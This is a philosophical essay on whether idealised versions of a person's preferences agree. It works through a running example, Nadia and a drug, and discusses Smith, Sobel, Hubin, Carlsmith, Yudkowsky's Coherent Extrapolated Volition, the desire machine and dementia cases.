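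Raibley would select actual attitudes differently. He objects that many desire theories count satisfying an urge to knock down icicles, or a compulsion to wash one's hands, as just as good for a person as achieving what she cares about most. On the values-based theory he starts from, a person's good depends mainly on her success in pursuing goals, relationships and activities that she cares about for their own sake and stably identifies with. This excludes the unwilling addict's craving, whether or not he enjoys the drug, and may include the willing addict's. But the theory implies that people don't really value something if they are ignorant of its true nature, so someone still has to decide how much a person must know about a thing for it to count as one of her values.

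If we don't idealise Nadia's preferences, we may have to accept that changing what she wants against her will can be good for her. Suppose somebody offers her an injection that would make her love a harmless drug, along with a lifetime's supply of it. She refuses because she doesn't want to become a person who looks forward to the drug. If he injects her anyway, he frustrates that desire once, but every morning afterwards she gets something she wants. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime, he may well have made her better off. A defender of the theory can reply that he still had no right to inject her, since a theory of welfare isn't a theory of what people may do to each other. But the theory still offers little support to anyone who thinks her refusal showed what she really wanted.

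## Whether different idealisations agree

Someone who thinks Nadia's refusal showed what she really wanted could argue that every sensible way of correcting her preferences would lead her to refuse. The same reply works against the argument from changing environments, because if every sensible procedure gives the same result, nobody has to say which one is correct.

Agreement would also suggest that there was a true idealisation to find. If ten procedures each ranked soup and crisps by tossing a coin, all ten would agree only about once in 512 tries, so agreement among ten real procedures would probably not be chance. It might come from a settled preference of Nadia's, or from an assumption shared by the people who devised the procedures, such as that calm people judge better than hungry ones.

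### Would all rational people agree?

The philosopher Michael Smith made a much bolder claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that we can have some confidence that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires, whatever they wanted to begin with. A fully rational agent, in his sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to make her desires coherent and justified. If he is right, a fully rational Nadia would end up with the same desires whether she grew up on crisps or on soup, and even if someone had injected her with a drug.

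Reasoning will not make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but this is compatible with Smith's view that rational agents' desires would converge, because he treats a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains this with Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He also wants not to be cruel, even in a situation where he would want to be, so this is an ideal. Smith's rational agents can have different tastes, but they must agree about which preferences are tastes and have the same ideals.

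The distinction explains why Nadia's wants for crisps and for the drug seem so different, although something in her surroundings caused both. If she imagines having grown up on soup, she is probably happy for that Nadia to eat soup, so her preference for crisps is a taste. If she imagines craving the drug, she may still want herself to go without it. However, Frankfurt's willing addict would treat the drug as a taste, and Smith needs full rationality to remove that disagreement. Sobel points out that it would also have to remove purely personal ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, and they don't think others are irrational for not sharing this ideal.

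Smith's main evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on truths that reasoning can discover. He adds that argument has helped to end disagreements that once looked permanent. Sobel replies that much of this agreement had other causes. People often started with the same moral vocabulary and upbringing, relied on religious authority or false beliefs, or were in no position to object. Sobel also remarks that if agreement among actual rational agents were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. It isn't enough, because Smith's claim is about all possible rational agents.

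A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, which people can justify by reasoning alone. It argues that we have as much reason to expect perfectly coherent sets of desires to converge as perfectly coherent sets of a priori beliefs. This is a fair challenge to anyone who takes agreement in mathematics for granted and dismisses agreement in desires without argument. But two mathematicians who disagree about a theorem can look for a gap in the proof, whereas if Nadia loves crisps and her neighbour loves soup, neither need have made a mistake.

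Smith also held that if rational agents would not converge, nobody would have any reason to do anything. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, since it makes Nadia's reason to avoid pain depend on whether every possible rational creature would agree with her. A defender of uniqueness needs only the weaker claim that the acceptable procedures agree when they start from Nadia, and a lucky fact about human nature, or about her, would be enough to make that claim true.

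### One starting point, several results

Hubin's argument in *Converging on values* (1999) bears more directly on Nadia, because it concerns what can happen to a single set of desires. Hubin calls one set of desires an admissible successor of another if someone can get from the old set to the new one by correcting her beliefs and deliberating properly, without any rational error. His underdetermination thesis is that at least one set of desires has more than one admissible successor. He compares this to the way many theories can fit the same finite set of observations.

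Hubin uses one example to ask why tidier desires should be more justified, and it also shows how this could happen. A woman wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. She could tidy up her desires by starting to want blackberries and no longer wanting oranges, so that she wants all the berries and none of the citrus fruit. She could also start to want blackberries and tangerines, so that she wants all five. Each solution changes two desires and gives her a simple rule. He asks what mistake she was making in the first place, and it is hard to name one.

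He also suggests that deliberation could make people disagree more. Two people who differ slightly about income tax might think hard, learn all the facts, and end up one a radical egalitarian and the other a defender of unrestrained markets. His divergence hypothesis is that this can happen to some conceivable agents.

Both claims are very plausible, but they show little about any particular person. Even though some possible set of desires has two successors, Nadia's may not, and if it does, the two may never disagree about a choice she actually faces. Hubin says he is pessimistic about real people too, but his argument is mainly about conceivable ones. To show that Nadia's idealisations disagree, one needs a case that could happen to her.

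### The order of the steps

Suppose that correcting Nadia's preferences about a drug involves learning what it does and finding out what it is like. If she reads a leaflet first, she learns that many users come to crave the drug without enjoying it, so she never tries it. If she tries the drug first, she feels a rush, and when she then reads the leaflet she decides it is exaggerated and keeps using the drug. In both cases she is content with how things turned out.

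The abstaining Nadia still doesn't know what the drug is like, so one could argue that her idealisation is incomplete. If she tries it, both Nadias will have taken both steps, but they may still disagree. She has already read the leaflet, so she may recognise her first craving as the trap it described and stop at once, whereas the Nadia who began with the drug was already looking forward to her next dose when she read the same leaflet.

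It would make no difference whether Nadia read the leaflet or tried the drug first if she were only revising her beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the drug will harm her. A warning leaflet is four times as likely if the drug is harmful, so reading it multiplies the odds by 4. A pleasant first trial is half as likely if the drug is harmful, so it halves them. She ends with odds of 2 to 1 in either order. But suppose the drug also makes her ignore warnings, so that a leaflet has no effect on her afterwards. If she tries the drug first, she then ends with odds of 1 to 2.

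In this case we can justify putting the leaflet first without assuming that the drug is bad. Whether the drug will harm her doesn't depend on the order in which she finds out, and anyone who ignores evidence is more likely to misjudge the harm. The general rule is that no step should damage her ability to take in the later ones, so she should also sleep before reading a contract, whatever its terms.

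The rule is less useful if the drug leaves her reasoning intact and changes only how much she cares about her health. She then believes everything in the leaflet but doesn't mind. Neither order damages her ability to learn, and saying the drug damages her ability to care properly would assume the answer.

Another possible rule is for Nadia to begin with whatever she can most easily undo. She can read the leaflet today and still try the drug tomorrow, but once she has tried it, she can't undo that. This is good advice for a real person, who has to live with the result. In an imaginary procedure, though, she can always start again, so she has much less reason to follow it. The rule could also protect her current views. For example, someone from a strict household might study the case against wine for twenty years before trying it.

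Giving every order equal weight still leaves a choice about what counts as one step, and that choice can affect the result. With one leaflet and one trial, the trial comes first in half of the possible orders. If someone cuts the leaflet into three pages and counts each as a step, the trial comes first in only a quarter of them.

### Carlsmith's three problems

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines what he calls idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after some idealisation.

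Carlsmith had taken something like this as his best guess, but he finds three problems with it, which he calls indeterminacy, circularity and passivity. He introduces them with Clippy, an imaginary robot that wants only paperclips and has this goal written in one place in its program. An engineer could make Clippy cleverer and check that the goal was still there. People's values aren't written in one place, and on this view Nadia's values are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can require the idealisation to keep them the same.

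Indeterminacy arises because learning the facts doesn't settle every conflict between a person's attitudes. Carlsmith gives eight cases that make idealisation attractive, and he thinks only one of them, about a man who loves a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, is simply a factual mistake. In the others, the person has to let one attitude overrule another. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. This larger self can't explain the appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The larger self may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien with the same childhood memories.

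For example, a novel might regularly turn its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too considers it brainwashing, but after reading it he would say it had enlightened him. Full information seems to include having read the book, so he can't use full information to decide whether the book would mislead him.

If Joe asks which procedure he would choose once idealised, the problem becomes circular. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting system to choose a voting system. A procedure might at least have to be endorsed by the people it idealises, but that requirement is too easy to meet. People whom a procedure has completely remade may be glad of it, as with the stable end points reached by changing environments. There is also always a further check to add. If the standard is what ten copies of Joe would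 conclude after a thousand years, one can ask why it isn't a hundred copies and a billion years.

Passivity would remain a problem even if somebody solved the other two. Suppose Nadia has full information and wonders what to have for dinner. If she should do whatever she would do with full information, she can only wait and see what she does. Carlsmith thinks that at some point she has to choose without trying to match an existing standard.

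Carlsmith therefore proposes treating hypothetical selves as advisers. He trusts a ghostly version of himself that can see the whole world but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost copied itself, altered its mind and founded a civilisation, he would still be interested in what it valued, but he would trust it less as it became harder to understand. He would decide how far to defer to it. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self.

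Some choices can still be mistakes even if different idealisation procedures disagree. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake for him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to do so. He also allows that the procedures might converge, or agree closely enough for practical purposes.

One reader accepted that an ideal self is a poor definition of what is good but objected that it is still a useful guide. He suggested taking small steps, with the person approving each one first, and starting with urgent problems such as the risk of catastrophe. This would protect Nadia from brainwashing that she would never agree to. But she could approve every step on a path to abstaining, and also every step on a path to using the drug. The reader acknowledged that even the simplest steps involve value judgements and can change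 the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

Another reader would trust a wiser version of himself only while it stayed within the limits of an evolved human mind, because human judgement may become unreliable outside them. This is a sensible reason to distrust the galaxy-sized Joe, but it doesn't apply to the altruist or the two Nadias, who stay within those limits.

A third compared the view to a stopgap in mathematics. When people understood less about mathematics, they might have said that you should believe whatever an ideal version of yourself would believe, without thinking that this made theorems true. Idealising subjectivism could be a similar placeholder until somebody works out what morality really is. Carlsmith had once thought of it this way and still had some sympathy with the idea, but he had come to doubt that "follow your idealisation procedure" is definite enough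 even for a stopgap.

The most important objection for Nadia is that she can't step outside her own life to choose her advisers. The advice she gets would depend on which advisers she picks and how she consults them, and those choices could be affected by whether she is hungry or which book she has just read. Carlsmith replied that he meant only to say that a person can take responsibility for her decision, not to solve the problem of disagreement. That seems right, but it means her decision can't be evidence of a true preference she had all along.

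### Planning for disagreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposal Dearnaley borrowed for cases like the love of sugar, expected that extrapolations might disagree and tried to allow for this. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should start from what people would want if they were wiser and had grown up farther together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred has decided on A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B.

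Harder cases need some measure of how far to trust an extrapolation, and he suggests three:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can do better than that, his volition is spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree about the diamond, might need years of education to accept another conclusion, and could find a third incomprehensible.

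People's wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree, their extrapolations on the point are neither spread out nor muddled, and nobody strongly disagrees. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

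If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. Yudkowsky later explained, in a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that "coherent" was never a prediction that extrapolated wishes would agree. The machine should act only where those wishes agree. If there are several possible end points, it should keep acceptable options open rather than pick one itself.

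Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about how much agreement an action needs might not belong in the starting procedure. That procedure's main task was to find out what procedure people would want instead, and the rules could make it too hard for people to switch to a better one.

The plan concerns humanity as a whole, but its caution can also apply to Nadia. Her future with the drug is spread, since she abstains if she reads first and uses it if she tries it first. A cautious helper would therefore not push her to take it, and might keep it away from her. But if she is already taking it, removing it looks like steering her towards a particular future, so the same caution seems to favour leaving her alone. The helper's decision then depends on whether she has started the drug when he arrives. He also can't always keep her options open, because the effects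 of some doses are hard to reverse.

For a group, the result can also depend on whether people's preferences are combined before or after they are extrapolated. A commenter in a discussion called *CEV* thought it much better to find humanity's coherent wishes first and then extrapolate them, since people's minds differ less when reality constrains them than when they indulge in fantasy. Another replied that social life makes people behave alike without necessarily giving them the same values. For example, Nadia and a flatmate may agree to cook pasta every Tuesday although neither would choose it alone. Extrapolating from their agreement would give them both more pasta, while extrapolating from each person's preferences first might never lead to pasta.

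Yudkowsky grants that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He would look for one that stood out and, failing that, accept any of them as long as humanity ended up in a nice place to live. He says the programmers' choices, or even a bird chirping outside their window, could make a huge difference to which one results. His proposal therefore allows for several end points, but it relies on being able to recognise a nice place to live, and people who had reached different end points might disagree about that.

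### Earlier and later selves

Procedures can also give different results because they consult the same person at different times. *The Desire Machine* describes hypothetical neurosurgery that makes someone want everything that actually happens. Robert Nozick's better-known experience machine instead simulates a world that fits its users' desires. After the surgery, the patient never feels frustrated again, and sinks into lethargy because there is nothing she wants to change. If a person's life goes better the more of her desires come true, the operation is enormously good for her, yet most people would think it a disaster.

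One explanation is that she should judge the operation by the desires she has beforehand, but this makes almost any change of desire look like a mistake, because people are less likely to get something once they have stopped wanting it. A girl who wants to be an astronaut would be wrong to grow into a woman who doesn't. Judging by her later desires avoids this problem, but favours whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. By that standard, wanting to take up woodworking would be better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting whatever is going to happen anyway would be best of all.

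*The Desire Machine* argues that requiring new desires to be a coherent extension of the old ones does not separate growing up from the operation. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, yet there is nothing wrong with having acquired them. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since a person with no desires has no conflicts. And even if coherence gave someone a reason not to have the operation, a theory that counts satisfied desires would still imply that she was better off afterwards.

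The paper's own solution is that desires can be fitting or unfitting, as fear is fitting when the thing feared could cause harm. A desire is fitting to the extent that its object is worth desiring. Satisfying it then benefits the person in proportion to how fitting it is, so that, leaving aside how strong each desire is,

well-being = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ,

where each *f* is the fittingness of one satisfied desire. The machine gives her many satisfied desires, but they have little weight, and the paper holds that some of them, such as desires for the world's injustices, have none.

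Whether this keeps people out of the machine depends on how many desires are satisfied and how fitting each one is. Suppose a woman outside the machine has 20 satisfied desires with a fittingness of 0.9 each, for a total of 18. Inside, she would have only trivial desires satisfied, such as for the pavement to be grey, but 1,000 of them. If each has a fittingness of 0.01, they total 10 and she should stay out, but at 0.02 they total 20 and she should go in. Since countless trivial things happen every day, the theory has to give most of these desires no weight or cap their total.

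Dementia is a real condition that raises the same conflict as the imaginary surgery. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Mr Amato, who walks around his care home half undressed and doesn't seem to mind, although he used to regard privacy and propriety as part of living with dignity. Ms Bell takes joy in giving her friends and neighbours heirlooms that she once very much wanted to keep in the family. Their children wonder whether the earlier values still count.

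On what Franklin-Hall calls the Presentist Model, a person's former values don't count, because nobody can have an interest in something they can no longer care about. On the Status Model, a person's present outlook has sole authority until she loses some important capacity, after which authority passes to her former values. Ronald Dworkin thought this happens when she no longer has a sense of her life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska put it much later, when the person can no longer value or even care about anything, so Ms Bell's pleasure in giving would still decide the matter. Franklin-Hall finds it strange that former values should count only after such a loss. He asks why they don't normally count for healthy people if they matter, and why they should start to count when someone falls ill if they don't.

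Franklin-Hall's own Revision Model applies to one value at a time. A person revises a value only if she is answerable for having given it up, which requires that she can still understand what she used to care about and why. If Ms Bell understands why the heirlooms mattered and now thinks that giving is better, she has changed her mind. If she can no longer understand why they mattered, keeping them in the family remains her last genuine verdict, even though she still cares about other things. Her daughter may find it hard to tell which is true, because Ms Bell makes a joke and changes the subject when reminded. Franklin-Hall is discussing only what is in Ms Bell's interests, and he doesn't say that anyone should take the heirlooms back.

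The model works well for the girl who wanted to be an astronaut. As an adult she can remember why the idea appealed to her and has given it up, so nobody is obliged to help her pursue it. The model may also explain what is wrong with the desire machine, if the patient is afterwards too contented to think critically about what she used to want. The teacher who gambles while on his medication is a harder case, because he understands perfectly well why he used to save his money. If that understanding were enough to make him answerable, the model would count his gambling as a change of mind, and his family would need another reason to say that the drug had overridden what he wanted.

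### Four ways to respond

Suppose that the Nadia who reads the leaflet first ranks soup above crisps and crisps above the drug, while the Nadia who tries the drug first ranks the drug above soup and soup above crisps. Neither has made a mistake that the other can point to. There are at least four things one could say about what Nadia wants:

| Response | Soup or crisps? | Soup or the drug? |
|---|---|---|
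| Accept only what both rankings share | soup | no answer |
| Relativise the answer to a procedure | soup, on either procedure | soup if she reads first, the drug if she tries it first |
| Let Nadia decide | whichever she settles on | whichever she settles on |
| Ask which desires are fitting | whichever is more worth wanting | whichever is more worth wanting |

Accepting only what the rankings share works like the relation of unambiguous choice in welfare economics, with procedures in place of choices. It never overrules one informed Nadia in favour of the other, but it gives no answer about the drug, which is where she most needed help. A relative with no answer will probably leave things as they are, which favours whichever Nadia's preference is already being followed.

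Relativising keeps both rankings in full. Nadia wants soup relative to one procedure and the drug relative to the other, much as a town can be north of one city and south of another. Smith complained that relativism about reasons leaves people talking past each other, because each person uses "reason" to mean a reason for himself. Sobel answered that two people can disagree about a third person's reasons. If that person has a single set of informed desires, they are disagreeing about what it contains. This defence is weaker when the third person is Nadia, who has two sets. A friend who says she wants soup and a friend who says she wants the drug may both be right. Their remaining dispute is about which procedure to use when they help her, and relativism can describe that dispute but not settle it.

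If Nadia decides, the answer at least comes from her. She can hear from both informed selves and adopt one ranking as her own. Unlike the relativist's answer, this gives her friends something to act on. But part of the appeal of idealisation was that she could be wrong about what she wants, and a decision that creates her preference can't be a mistake about it. She might decide differently after a dose, or on another day. And if she becomes too ill to decide before she has thought about it, her friends have nothing to go by.

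Only the appeal to fitting desires could show that one of the informed Nadias is wrong. It would also answer Enoch's challenge by giving corrected desires something to track. *The Desire Machine* accepts that this means giving up the idea that things are good for Nadia purely because of what she wants. The standard can still vary between creatures, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. But a defender of this view still has to explain what makes the drug worth wanting or not for a woman who has tried it, believes the leaflet and wants another dose.
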